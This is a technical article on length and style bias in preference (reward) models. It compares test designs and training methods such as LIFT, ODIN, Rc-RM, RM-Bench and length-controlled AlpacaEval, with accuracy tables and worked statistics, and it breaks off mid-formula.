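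A reversed pair would be hard to interpret in a test set. If a model picked the correct 37-word answer over a wrong 22-word one under a 30-word limit, it might have given the limit no weight, or only less weight than correctness. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by using the two rewrites of the chosen answer that they already made for the quality set. The rewrites are meant to be equally good, so which one should win depends only on the limit.

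The correct bread answer has a 16-word version and a 40-word version, so a limit of 25 words falls between them. If the limit in the prompt is "25 words or less", the 16-word version is the chosen answer and the 40-word version is the rejected one, and if it is "25 words or more", the labels are reversed. The standard LIFT format sets only a maximum, and Cai and colleagues added minimum limits to it. Yuan and colleagues also tried minimum limits, with the wording "at least".

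The range of possible limits includes both end points, so a pair can end up with no right answer. For example, both versions of the bread answer comply with a limit of "40 words or less". This should be rare unless the two versions are nearly equal in length.

### What an accuracy of 50% means on the length set

The result for a model that ignores the limit depends on how often each kind of limit occurs. Let $q$ be the share of pairs with an "or less" limit, and let $t$ be the share of pairs in which the model picks the longer version, whatever the limit. The model is right when it picks the shorter version under "or less" or the longer one under "or more", so its accuracy is

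$$A_{\text{length}} = q\,(1-t) + (1-q)\,t$$

A model that always picks the longer version gets 0% if every limit is a maximum ($q=1$) and 100% if every limit is a minimum. With an even mix ($q=0.5$), the formula gives 50% for any value of $t$, so models that always pick the longer version, always pick the shorter version or choose at random all have the same expected score. An accuracy near 50% on an evenly mixed set therefore shows that the model's choices don't depend on the limit, but not whether they depend on length.

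Cai and colleagues define both upper and lower length limits, but explain how they built the length set only for upper limits ("or less"). Their results suggest that the set contains roughly equal numbers of each. The baseline models score between 49% and 53% on it, although models of this kind gave higher scores to longer versions of an answer when the meaning stayed the same. Suppose such a model picks the longer version in 90% of pairs regardless of the limit. It would score 10% if every limit were "or less", and between 49% and 53% only if about 46% to 51% of the limits were.

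The reported percentages also suggest an even mix of "or less" and "or more" pairs. Nearly all the length accuracies correspond to a whole number of correct pairs out of 312. For example, 49.04% is 153 pairs and 52.88% is 165. The quality set has two pairs for each prompt, so if no prompt lost just one of its pairs, the set's 376 or 312 pairs come from 188 or 156 prompts. Either number is smaller than 312, so some prompts must have supplied more than one length pair. The simplest explanation is that 156 prompts each supplied one pair with "or less" and one with "or more". A model that ignored the limit would then get one of the two pairs right for each prompt, or 156 out of 312. The six baseline models got between 153 and 165.

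High length accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because a model can get every pair right by reacting only to "or less" or "or more" in the prompt, without using the number in the limit. That number always lies between the two lengths, so the shorter version is correct whenever the prompt contains "or less" and the longer one is correct whenever it contains "or more".

Cai and colleagues found this behaviour in policies they trained on LIFT pairs with both kinds of limit. They used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate preference model. In a test where the maximum limits averaged 180 words, answers from the policy built on the basic Llama model stayed within the maximum limit 98.75% of the time. These answers averaged fewer than 7 words, and GPT-4o rated them better than the starting model's in only 0.25% of cases.

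To test whether a preference model uses the number in a length limit, the team ran another test that keeps the two answers the same and changes the limit. It uses source pairs in which the chosen answer is the shorter one, as in the bread example, where the original answers have 22 and 37 words. For this pair, the procedure gives eight "or less" limits: 2, 12, 22, 27, 32, 37, 47 and 57 words. The first two are 20 and 10 words below the shorter answer's length, the middle four run in equal steps from the shorter length to the longer, and the last two are 10 and 20 words above the longer length.

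With a limit of 2 or 12 words, both answers are too long, so the gap between their scores should reflect only their quality. From 22 to 32 words, only the correct answer is short enough, so the gap should widen. From 37 words on, both are short enough, so the gap should return to its original size. A model that reacted only to the words "or less" would show the same gap at all eight limits.

Preference models trained with the LIFT pairs passed part of this test. The gap widened and then narrowed, but it settled at a different level from where it started, although the two answers and the difference in their quality had not changed. For models trained with the team's own method, the gap returned to roughly its starting level. The two kinds of model have similar accuracies on the length set itself, so moving the limit reveals a difference that the simpler test misses.

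### Three meanings of length accuracy

"Length accuracy" has two meanings. For a preference model, it is accuracy on the length test set, which measures whether the model rewards an answer for obeying a stated length limit. Cai and colleagues also use the term for the share of a policy's generated answers that obey the limit. Yuan and colleagues instead report the share that violate the limit, which they call the violation rate.

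In their tests, a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 broke the length limit in 49.3% of 802 prompts. The limit for each prompt was the length of the shortest answer that three strong models gave when they had no limit. Those models are old now, but *LARFT*, a 2026 paper on training models to control the length of their answers, still describes precise control as a persistent challenge. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, who built the Length Instruction Following Evaluation Benchmark, also found that models asked for something like a 10,000-word novel often write far too little, stop early or refuse.

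A policy can also meet length limits by accident. Cai and colleagues trained the base Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on ordinary comparisons, and the resulting policy met 5.74% of maximum limits. When they changed "or less" to "or more" and kept the same numbers, it met 99.75%, because it wrote long answers anyway. The average is 52.7%, close to what a length-biased preference model scores on the length set, for much the same reason.

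Accuracy on pairs sorted by length measures something different from accuracy on the length set. The prompts in the sorted pairs contain no word limit, and the labels record which answer people thought better. High accuracy on the pairs where the chosen answer is longer may be a symptom of length bias, whereas high accuracy on the length set is a sign that the model takes the word limit into account.

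Neutrality tests measure how much a preference model's score changes with length when the answers are equally good and the prompt sets no length limit. Cai and colleagues, for example, scored each chosen answer at three lengths. No version is the right choice, so the result is not strictly an accuracy. Scores from ODIN, an older remedy for length bias, rose and fell across the versions, while scores from the team's own method stayed almost flat.

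The table compares the three measurements for two imaginary models. One is the length-only scorer. The other judges content well and is neutral about length, but ignores word limits.

| Measurement | Length-only scorer | Neutral model that ignores limits | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the length set, with an even mix of limits | 50% | about 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy on pairs sorted by length (chosen longer, rejected longer) | 100% and 0% | high on both | high on both |
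| Share of equally good pairs in which the model picks the longer answer | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |

A preference model can be neutral about length and still favor answers that obey a length limit. An ideal one would score the 16-word and 40-word bread answers about the same when the prompt is only the question, but score the 16-word answer clearly higher when the prompt also asks for 25 words or less.

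## Why do the quality and length scores of one model disagree?

Cai and colleagues tested four kinds of preference model on both test sets. All four start from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and are trained on the same OpenAssistant comparisons. One comes close to the ideal on the length set but does only slightly better than a baseline model on the quality set.

| Preference model | Quality accuracy | Length accuracy | Average of the two |
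|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.59% | 49.04% | 52.3% |
| LIFT-plus | 60.11% | 95.19% | 77.7% |
| ODIN | 60.90% | 50.64% | 55.8% |
| Rc-RM | 72.44% | 93.27% | 82.9% |

LIFT-plus is the team's extension of LIFT, and its training pairs include minimum as well as maximum word limits. ODIN is the older remedy, which has separate outputs for quality and length. Rc-RM (response-conditioned reward model) is the team's own method.

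LIFT-plus has an average accuracy of about 78% across the two sets. A model that scored 78% on each set would have the same average, but it would pick the worse answer in 22% of the quality pairs, compared with 40% for LIFT-plus. Pooling the pairs is no better, because the result depends on how many pairs each set has. LIFT-plus gets 226 of 376 quality pairs and 297 of 312 length pairs right, which is 76% overall. With twice as many length pairs and the same accuracy on each set, the pooled figure would be 82%.

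The scores can be this far apart because the two sets test different abilities. No prompt in the quality set contains a word limit, so being able to apply one doesn't raise a model's score there. The two answers in a length pair are meant to be equally good, so judging content well doesn't help a model choose between them.

### Word limits are easy to learn

On the length set, a model needs to learn only one rule, which works for every topic: longer answers should score higher when the prompt contains "or more" and lower when it contains "or less". Baseline models already give longer answers higher scores, so training only has to reverse this for "or less". No single rule like this exists for content. Knowing that bread goes stale faster in the fridge doesn't help with a question about leap years, and the models had only about 2,300 human comparisons to learn from.

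Cai and colleagues tracked both accuracies while they trained LIFT-plus versions of this Llama model and of the small instruction-tuned Qwen2. In both runs, length accuracy rose quickly and quality accuracy rose slowly. After length accuracy peaked, quality accuracy fell and then levelled off.

The loss function may explain this, because training changes a model little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. If the word limit alone puts the chosen answer 3 points ahead, the gradient on the scores is only about a tenth as large as it is for a tie. The pair then does little to train the model to recognise why one answer is better than the other.

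The labels in LIFT data make content even less useful. In half of those pairs, the limit falls between the two answers' lengths and so determines which answer is labelled better. In Yuan and colleagues' data, the limit reversed people's choice in nearly two thirds of these pairs, so a model that predicted human preference perfectly would score below chance on them.

Adding minimum length limits changes that share but doesn't solve the problem. The correct 22-word bread answer beats the wrong 37-word one under "30 words or less" but loses to it under "30 words or more". If each source pair appears once with each kind of limit, the label matches people's choice exactly half the time, so content doesn't help predict the label.

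But the reversed labels are probably not the main cause. The team also trained models on a version of the data that keeps every human label, presumably by using only limits that the preferred answer obeys. Length accuracy stayed between 85% and 92% for the four models tested. Quality accuracy rose by 0.6, 3.1 and 6.4 points for three models and fell by 3.5 for the fourth. None finished more than 2.5 points above its baseline. Even without reversals, the limit still predicts every label, so the model can still ignore the content. In another version, the team replaced each question with the words "empty prompt" and left only the limit, and length accuracy was still about 86% to 91%.

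Cai and colleagues think that learning the limits damaged the models' judgement of quality, but their results for all six models are mixed.

| Quality accuracy | Baseline | LIFT-plus | ODIN | Rc-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, basic | 59.14% | 58.78% | 56.12% | 69.55% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 60.75% | 60.11% | 63.56% | 71.47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, basic | 54.26% | 59.31% | 60.90% | 70.74% |
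| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 59.31% | 53.99% | 67.55% | 73.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, basic | 59.04% | 51.34% | 60.37% | 70.51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 55.59% | 60.11% | 60.90% | 72.44% |

LIFT-plus has lower quality accuracy than the baseline for four models and higher for two, with an average loss of 0.7 points. When the team trained three models on Anthropic's comparisons instead, LIFT-plus was below the baseline each time, by 0.6, 5.1 and 4.8 points. LIFT-plus may slightly reduce quality accuracy. It is clearer that length accuracy rose from about 50% to between 84% and 95% without any general improvement in quality accuracy.

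Learning to apply limits did not remove the length bias either. When the team scored the same good answer at three lengths, with no limit in the prompt, the LIFT-plus scores still rose with length, as the baseline scores did. One would expect this from a model that has learned to treat "or less" as an exception and otherwise still favours long answers.

LIFT-plus also failed part of the test that changes the length limit but keeps the answers the same. Once both answers met the limit, the gap between their scores did not return to its original size, so the limit was still affecting how the model compared them even though it no longer distinguished them.

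### An exception

The results differed for one model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. With it, LIFT-plus ended at 68.91% on the quality set and only 67.63% on the length set, compared with 58.01% and 53.53% for the baseline.

For the first 60 training steps or so, the run looked like the others, with length accuracy rising and quality accuracy below the baseline's. Then length accuracy dropped sharply and quality accuracy began to climb. Cai and colleagues suspect that the change has to do with this particular model, but they have no further explanation. The basic version of the same model followed the usual pattern, scoring 60.26% on quality and 87.82% on length.

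The model got 34 more of the 312 quality pairs right, too large a gain to explain by luck in the choice of test pairs. LIFT-plus training can therefore improve the judgement of content, even if it usually doesn't. The sudden swap also fits the idea that the two cues compete during training, but with only one run, ordinary instability could also explain it.

### Taking length out of the score

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate length from quality inside the preference model. An ordinary preference model computes one number from its internal representation of the prompt and answer. ODIN computes two numbers from the same representation and is trained so that together they predict which answer people preferred. Extra terms in the loss push one output to correlate with length and the other not to. To train a policy, the developers discard the length output and use the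 other one.

ODIN should help on the quality set but not on the length set, and this is roughly what happened. Quality accuracy rose by 1 to 8 points for five of the six models and fell by 3 points for the small basic Qwen2. Length accuracy stayed between 49% and 54%. ODIN's training pairs don't teach the model what a word limit means, and the output that tracks length is removed before the test.

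ODIN's weakness may come from measuring dependence on length with a linear correlation, which can be zero even when the score depends on length. Suppose a model gives equally good answers of 50, 100 and 150 words the scores 1, 2 and 1. The correlation is zero, yet the model favours the middle length. ODIN's scores did rise and fall with length in the test that rewrites one answer at three lengths. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, make the same criticism of earlier remedies in general. Their method penalises mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only if knowing the length reveals nothing about the score.

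Cai and colleagues also object that length is sometimes part of what the user asked for. A model that retains no information about length can't reward an answer for keeping to 25 words.

### Comparing prompts instead of answers

Their alternative keeps length in the model but changes what the model compares. Ordinary training compares two answers to the same prompt, while response-conditioned training pairs the same answer with two prompts, one with a word limit and one without, and compares those. They call the underlying statistical model response-conditioned Bradley-Terry (Rc-BT).

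The model scores the correct 22-word bread answer twice, once after the plain question and once after the same question with "15 words or less" in front. The answer exceeds that limit, so training pushes the model to score it higher after the plain question. The wrong 37-word answer is paired with a limit it meets, such as "50 words or less", so training pushes the model to score it higher when the limit is included.

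Let $y^+$ be the chosen answer, $y^-$ the rejected one and $x$ the plain prompt. Let $x_1$ be the prompt with a limit that $y^+$ breaks, and $x_2$ the prompt with a limit that $y^-$ obeys. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rc}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x_1,y^+)\big)\Big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y^-)-r(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pairs and $\lambda$, usually 1, balances the two halves. Rc-RM learns from these pairs together with the ordinary human comparisons. A program can make the new pairs by counting words, so, as Cai and colleagues point out on their conference poster, the method needs no outside language model to produce training data.

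The same text appears on both sides of each new comparison, so the model has to use the prompt to get it right. Favouring long answers, confident ones or ones with bullet points doesn't help. The new pairs also never contradict the human labels. Ordinary training raises $r(x,y^+)$ and lowers $r(x,y^-)$. The first half of the new loss also raises $r(x,y^+)$, and the second half lowers $r(x,y^-)$. Training on a reversed LIFT pair, by contrast, pushes the answer people rejected above the one they chose.

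Rc-RM beat the baseline by 10 to 17 points on the quality set for all six models. Its length accuracy was between 85% and 93%, about the same as LIFT-plus. More training data alone doesn't explain the gain in quality, since LIFT-plus also adds pairs.

The team left out one half at a time to check that both were necessary. Removing either half returned quality accuracy to about the baseline's level and reduced length accuracy to between 33% and 46%. With only the chosen-answer half, the Llama model went wrong by scoring an answer lower whenever the prompt contained a limit, even one that the answer obeyed. The prompt with the limit always loses in that half, so the model never has to compare the limit with the answer's length.

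This explains the failure to learn, but not scores as low as 33%. Both answers in a length pair have the same prompt, so a fixed deduction for having a limit would cancel out. On a set with an even mix of maximum and minimum limits, accuracy should then be about 50%. Cai and colleagues describe the length results as hovering around 50%, but 33% on 312 pairs is far too low to fit that description. At least one of these models must have responded to the limits in the wrong direction, and it isn't clear why.

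With both halves in place, adding a limit should sometimes lower an answer's score and sometimes raise it. The team intends the model to determine which by comparing the limit with the answer's length. But the score should fall only for chosen answers and rise only for rejected ones, so a model could also satisfy the whole loss by distinguishing good answers from bad ones and giving a middling score to any answer that comes with a limit.

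The high length accuracy shows that Rc-RM learned to use the limits. But part of its gain in quality may come from this extra practice at telling good answers from bad, rather than from better handling of length. If half of the chosen answers had limits they met, and half of the rejected answers had limits they broke, the pattern would disappear and any remaining gain could be measured.

The team also varied the amount of new data, keeping all the chosen-answer pairs and adding the rejected-answer pairs a tenth at a time. Length accuracy rose quickly until about 30% of the rejected-answer pairs were included, then more slowly. Quality accuracy rose gradually throughout, so the word limits were again easier to learn.

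In another experiment, the team increased both halves together from nothing to the full amount. With 40% of the new pairs, the instruction-tuned Qwen2-1.5B made 61% of the gain in quality accuracy that it made with all of them, and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B made 64%. Most of the figures for the intermediate steps don't correspond to a whole number of test pairs, so they may be averages over several runs.

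Response-conditioned training also worked on formatting, another surface feature. Cai and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions with formatting requirements, then tested whether the models could still pick the right option after a program had reformatted one of the two options. The baselines scored 76.25%, 82.42% and 79.39%. Response-conditioned training raised these scores to 79.17%, 89.27% and 84.24%, while a LIFT-like method lowered them to 75.41%, 78.33% and 79.01%.

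### Reading the two scores together

The results include a real example of each combination of high and low scores. The percentages in the table are rounded.

| Quality | Length | Example | What the scores indicate | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Baseline, Llama-3.1-8B: 56%, 49% | Word limits don't affect its choices | Whether its errors on quality come from poor judgement or from length bias |
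| Low | High | LIFT-plus, Llama-3.1-8B: 60%, 95% | It responds correctly to "or less" and "or more" | Whether it favours long answers when the prompt has no limit |
| High | Low | ODIN, Qwen2.5-1.5B: 71%, 50% | It often finds the better answer whichever one is longer | Whether it scores equally good answers of different lengths the same |
| High | High | Rc-RM, Llama-3.1-8B: 72%, 93% | It can judge content and it can apply limits | What it does when the better answer breaks the limit |

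"High" is relative. A quality accuracy of 72% still means picking the worse answer in more than a quarter of the pairs.

A low length score doesn't matter if none of a developer's prompts ask for a particular length. In that case, accounting for length limits, as a model like the LIFT-plus one does, has no advantage over ignoring them, as a model like the ODIN one does. But if an assistant's users often ask for two sentences or a 500-word summary, the ODIN model would give the policy no extra reward for complying.

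The open question in the last row arises when, for example, a prompt asks for 25 words or less and the choice is between a correct answer of 27 words and a wrong one of 20. Under Yuan and colleagues' rule, the wrong answer would win, but many users would prefer the correct one. Neither test set contains such a pair, so a model with high scores on both could prefer either answer. The test with the moving limit doesn't settle the question either, because it uses only maximum limits and only pairs whose better answer is the shorter one, so the limit never counts against the better answer.

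### How large is the sampling error?

With a few hundred test pairs, a different selection of pairs could easily have moved these scores by several points. If the pairs are independent, a 95% interval for an accuracy $p$ on $n$ pairs is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For LIFT-plus on Llama's quality set, with $p=0.601$ and $n=376$, this gives 60.1% plus or minus 5.0 points. For Rc-RM, with $p=0.724$ and $n=312$, it gives 72.4% plus or minus 5.0 points. The interval is narrower when accuracy is close to 100%, so the margin on the 95.19% for the length set is only about 2.4 points.

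The pairs are not independent, because most prompts in the quality set have two pairs, with the same right and wrong content at different lengths. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's results on the two pairs from one prompt, the interval is multiplied by $\sqrt{1+\rho}$. A model that judges purely by content tends to get both pairs right or both wrong, so $\rho$ is positive. In the extreme case where $\rho$ is 1, the set is equivalent to only 188 independent pairs, and 5 points of uncertainty become 7.

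A length-biased model tends to get the pair with the longer correct answer right and the other pair wrong, so its results on the two pairs can be negatively correlated. The length-only scorer always gets exactly one of the two right, so it has no sampling error. The usual formula may therefore overstate the uncertainty for the baselines and understate it for Rc-RM.

A comparison between two models needs a different calculation. On Llama, LIFT-plus beat the baseline on the quality set by 4.5 points, or 17 pairs out of 376. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of this size, the interval for the difference would be about 7 points either way, so a 4.5-point lead would mean little. When both models are tested on the same set, the comparison depends only on the pairs that exactly one of them gets right. If those pairs split 37 to 20, the lead would be unlikely to be due to chance,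 but if they split 67 to 50, chance could reasonably explain it. The two accuracies alone don't show which split is closer to the real one.

None of these intervals covers the variation between training runs. The abrupt turn in the Qwen2.5-1.5B run suggests that this could be large.

### Were all the models tested on the same pairs?

A comparison on shared pairs also assumes that the pairs were the same, but the quality set seems to have changed size between tests. A score fits a set size if it equals a whole number of pairs out of that size, after rounding. Four of the baseline scores fit 376 pairs, and those of the two small Qwen2 baselines fit 372 (59.14% is 220 out of 372 and matches no whole number out of 376 or 312). Every ODIN score and all but one of the LIFT-plus scores fit 376. Five of the six Rc-RM scores fit 312 and not 376, including the 71.47% on the instruction-tuned Qwen2-1.5B,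 which is 223 out of 312.

The most likely explanation is that the team removed some pairs from the quality set between two rounds of testing. If they removed faulty ones, such as pairs whose rewritten answers had changed in quality, any model that judges well would score higher on the smaller set. Rc-RM's lead would look larger than it is.

For the instruction-tuned Llama, we can put a limit on the effect. Suppose the 312 pairs are what remained of the 376 after 64 were dropped. The baseline got 209 of the 376 right. Even if it got all 64 dropped pairs wrong, its accuracy on the rest would be 209 out of 312, or 67.0%, still 5.4 points below Rc-RM. Under the same assumption, LIFT-plus, with 226 correct answers, would tie with Rc-RM at 72.44%. It is very unlikely that LIFT-plus got all 64 wrong, but Rc-RM's true lead over it could be noticeably smaller than the 12 points in the table.

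A fairer comparison uses only the cases in which the baseline and Rc-RM fit a set of the same size. The six models provide one such case, and the team's additional experiments provide five more. In three of those five, the models were trained on Anthropic's comparisons instead of OpenAssistant's, but the kind of test was the same.

| Training data and model | Pairs | Baseline correct | Rc-RM correct | Difference |
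|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, Qwen2.5-7B, basic | 376 | 204 | 266 | 16.5 points |
| OpenAssistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, basic | 312 | 184 | 212 | 9.0 points |
| OpenAssistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 312 | 181 | 225 | 14.1 points |
| Anthropic, Qwen2-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 312 | 183 | 191 | 2.6 points |
| Anthropic, Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 312 | 195 | 204 | 2.9 points |
| Anthropic, Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 312 | 197 | 216 | 6.1 points |

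The gains remain large with OpenAssistant training data, so the change in the test set can't fully explain Rc-RM's lead over the baseline. The gains are much smaller with Anthropic's data, and the gains of 8 and 9 pairs could be due to chance.

Rc-RM's lead over ODIN is less secure. It is 37 pairs out of 376 with the base Qwen2.5-7B and 20 out of 312 with the base Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 5 pairs with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B trained on Anthropic's comparisons, Rc-RM got 204 pairs right and ODIN got 203.

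## What other test designs keep length from standing in for quality?

A low score on Cai and colleagues' quality set can come from poor judgement or length bias, and testing on pairs of equally long answers would show which. Some benchmarks include such pairs. Others pad an answer, match lengths, correct for length afterwards, or collect only pairs in which choosing by length gives the wrong answer. A scorer that used only length would get anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the design, so the same percentage can be good on one benchmark and poor on another.

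### Three styles of a right and a wrong answer

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-BENCH*, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts about general knowledge (chat), mathematics, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then a version with factual errors, and people checked both. For mathematics and code, the team sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety, the incorrect answer either refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one.

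These answers are long and use Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a plain detailed version, and summarised that version to make a concise one. Each answer therefore has three styles, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

Suppose a preference model adds 0.5 points for correctness, 0.6 for detail and 0.4 for Markdown. It might score the correct answer to a prompt at 2.0, 2.6 and 3.0 in the three styles, and the incorrect answer at 1.5, 2.1 and 2.5. The table shows the correct answer's lead in each comparison.

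| | Incorrect, concise (1.5) | Incorrect, detailed (2.1) | Incorrect, Markdown (2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise (2.0) | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Correct, detailed (2.6) | +1.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Correct, Markdown (3.0) | +1.5 | +0.9 | +0.5 |

Easy accuracy covers the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the richer style, and the model gets all three right. Normal accuracy covers the diagonal, where the styles match, and the model gets these right too. Hard accuracy covers the three cells above the diagonal, where the incorrect answer has the richer style, and the model gets one out of three. Its overall accuracy is 7 out of 9, or 78%. The model can tell the two answers apart when their styles match, so its two errors come from style.

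A scorer that always preferred the longer answer would get about 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. (It would probably do a little worse than 50% on the normal chat comparisons, because the detailed incorrect answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351.) Its overall accuracy would be about 50%, the same as random guessing, but the gap between its easy and hard accuracy would be about 100 points.

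One example from the paper is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment on quantum superposition. A preference model scored the correct answer 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer then raised its score to 4.66.

When the benchmark appeared in October 2024, the model with the best overall accuracy (70.1%) scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Thirteen of the twenty best models scored below 50% on the hard comparisons. One of the twenty, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, had the opposite pattern, with 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones. It is a chat model whose own word probabilities served as the score, and it apparently favoured the plainer answer. It would have ranked first by a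 wide margin on hard accuracy alone.

Papers from 2026 still find large gaps. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) compared ways of turning a language model's internal states into a score. The usual way reads the state at the last token, another averages the states over all tokens, and their own method, AdaJudge, learns how to combine several readings. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove style bias by weighting some training pairs more than others.

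| Preference model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, last token | 93.1% | 73.9% | 34.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, average of tokens | 86.0% | 72.2% | 43.6% | 67.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, last token | 79.1% | 60.2% | 34.7% | 58.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge | 92.2% | 66.0% | 21.1% | 59.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

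The first two models have the same overall accuracy, but their hard accuracies differ by almost 9 points. With Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, AdaJudge raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered hard accuracy by 13.6. The new model is better at distinguishing correct from incorrect responses when their styles match, but much more biased toward the richer style.

Reweighting had the reverse effect on Gemma. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0, so the gap between them shrank from 45 points to 17. Normal accuracy hardly changed. Style now influences the model less, but the model didn't get better at judging content. The shift was partly intended, because Wang and colleagues chose the weights by estimating how each training pair affected the model's losses on RM-Bench itself, aiming for worse results on the easy comparisons and better results on the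 hard ones. On RewardBench 2, which they had not used to choose the weights, accuracy fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.0%.

*BiasReducer* gives hard accuracies for five existing preference models, which average 52.5%, or 46.0% with the official weighting. The official scoring counts the four areas equally, while the paper counts every prompt equally, and a third of the prompts are in safety, by far the easiest area. The paper's weighting makes the results look like progress since 2024. For InternLM2, a 7-billion-parameter model among the five, the 2024 paper reported 45.1% and *BiasReducer* reports 58.25%, which falls to 46.9% when the areas are weighted equally.

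Length also varies between styles more in some areas than in others. The table's lengths are average token counts for the correct answers, and its last column is the average over the five models.

| Area | Prompts | Concise | Detailed | Markdown | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 40 | 351 | 423 | 26.1% |
| Code | 228 | 503 | 628 | 664 | 32.4% |
| Mathematics | 529 | 319 | 500 | 720 | 40.9% |
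| Safety | 441 | 25 | 172 | 385 | 84.7% |

The models do best on the safety answers, even though these vary most in length, by a factor of 15. A refusal differs so much in content from a set of instructions that even a large difference in style rarely outweighs it. In code, the longest style is only a third longer than the shortest, but the two programs may differ by a single faulty line. If that fault barely lowers a model's score, a small preference for the longer or better-formatted answer is enough to decide the comparison. Low hard accuracy is therefore a sign that style outweighs content in a model's scores, which can happen because style has a large effect or content has very little.

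### Padding the right answer

In their school mathematics experiment, Fein and colleagues hold correctness fixed and change only the length of the correct answer. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect attempt. The same model rewrote the correct attempt at two to three times the length, under instructions to keep the same result.

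| Preference model | Short correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins | Padded answer wins, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The short and padded versions of each correct answer are compared with the same incorrect answer. A scorer that always chose the longer answer would get nearly all of the padded comparisons right, but slightly under half of the short ones, because the incorrect answers are a few words longer on average than the short correct ones. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, comes fairly close to this pattern. The four newer models' accuracy falls by between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct answer is padded.

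The last column shows results after the team removed a length signal from the models' internal states. They averaged the difference between a model's states for padded and short answers, then subtracted the component along that direction from each new state. For the newer models, this recovered 2 to 19 points on the padded answers and changed the short comparisons by less than a point. DeBERTa fell to roughly chance, so its earlier score apparently came from length alone.

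The newer models may not be penalizing length itself. A small language model asked to inflate a finished solution may well produce clumsy or repetitive text, and the direction that separates padded answers from short ones would then reflect the clumsiness as well as the length. Fein and colleagues only require a model to keep ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one, even if it scores padding low.

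In RM-Bench's terms, the experiment has normal and easy comparisons but no hard ones, because nobody padded the incorrect answer. We can therefore only infer from DeBERTa's other results that it would prefer a long incorrect answer to a short correct one, though the inference is safe.

### Matching lengths, or subtracting their effect

Benchmarks for AI assistants are also subject to length bias, because the judge is often a language model that favors long answers. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares an assistant's answer to each of 805 instructions with a fixed baseline model's answer. The assistant's score is its win rate, which it can raise by writing longer answers.

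Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) matched answers by length in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. For their test, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five baseline answers to every instruction, one in each 200-word interval from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares a 270-word answer from the assistant, for example, with the baseline answer of 200 to 400 words.

Matching answers within 200-word intervals removes most of the difference in length, but a 390-word answer can still be paired with a 210-word one. A judge that always picked the longer answer would choose an assistant's answers about 50% of the time if their lengths fell at random within the intervals, and more often if they tended to fall near the top.

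The team tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, on both versions before and after preference training that also made the models' answers longer. On AlpacaEval, the training raised the win rates of the three model sizes by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. On AdapAlpaca, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so 68% to 84% of the improvement remained when answers were matched for length.

Matching assumes that an answer can be equally good at any length, a limitation Hu and colleagues acknowledge. If a question needs only two sentences, an 800-word baseline answer will be bad, so an assistant that also wrote 800 words will be compared with too weak a baseline.

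Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, left the answers alone and adjusted the result. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices, in which the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

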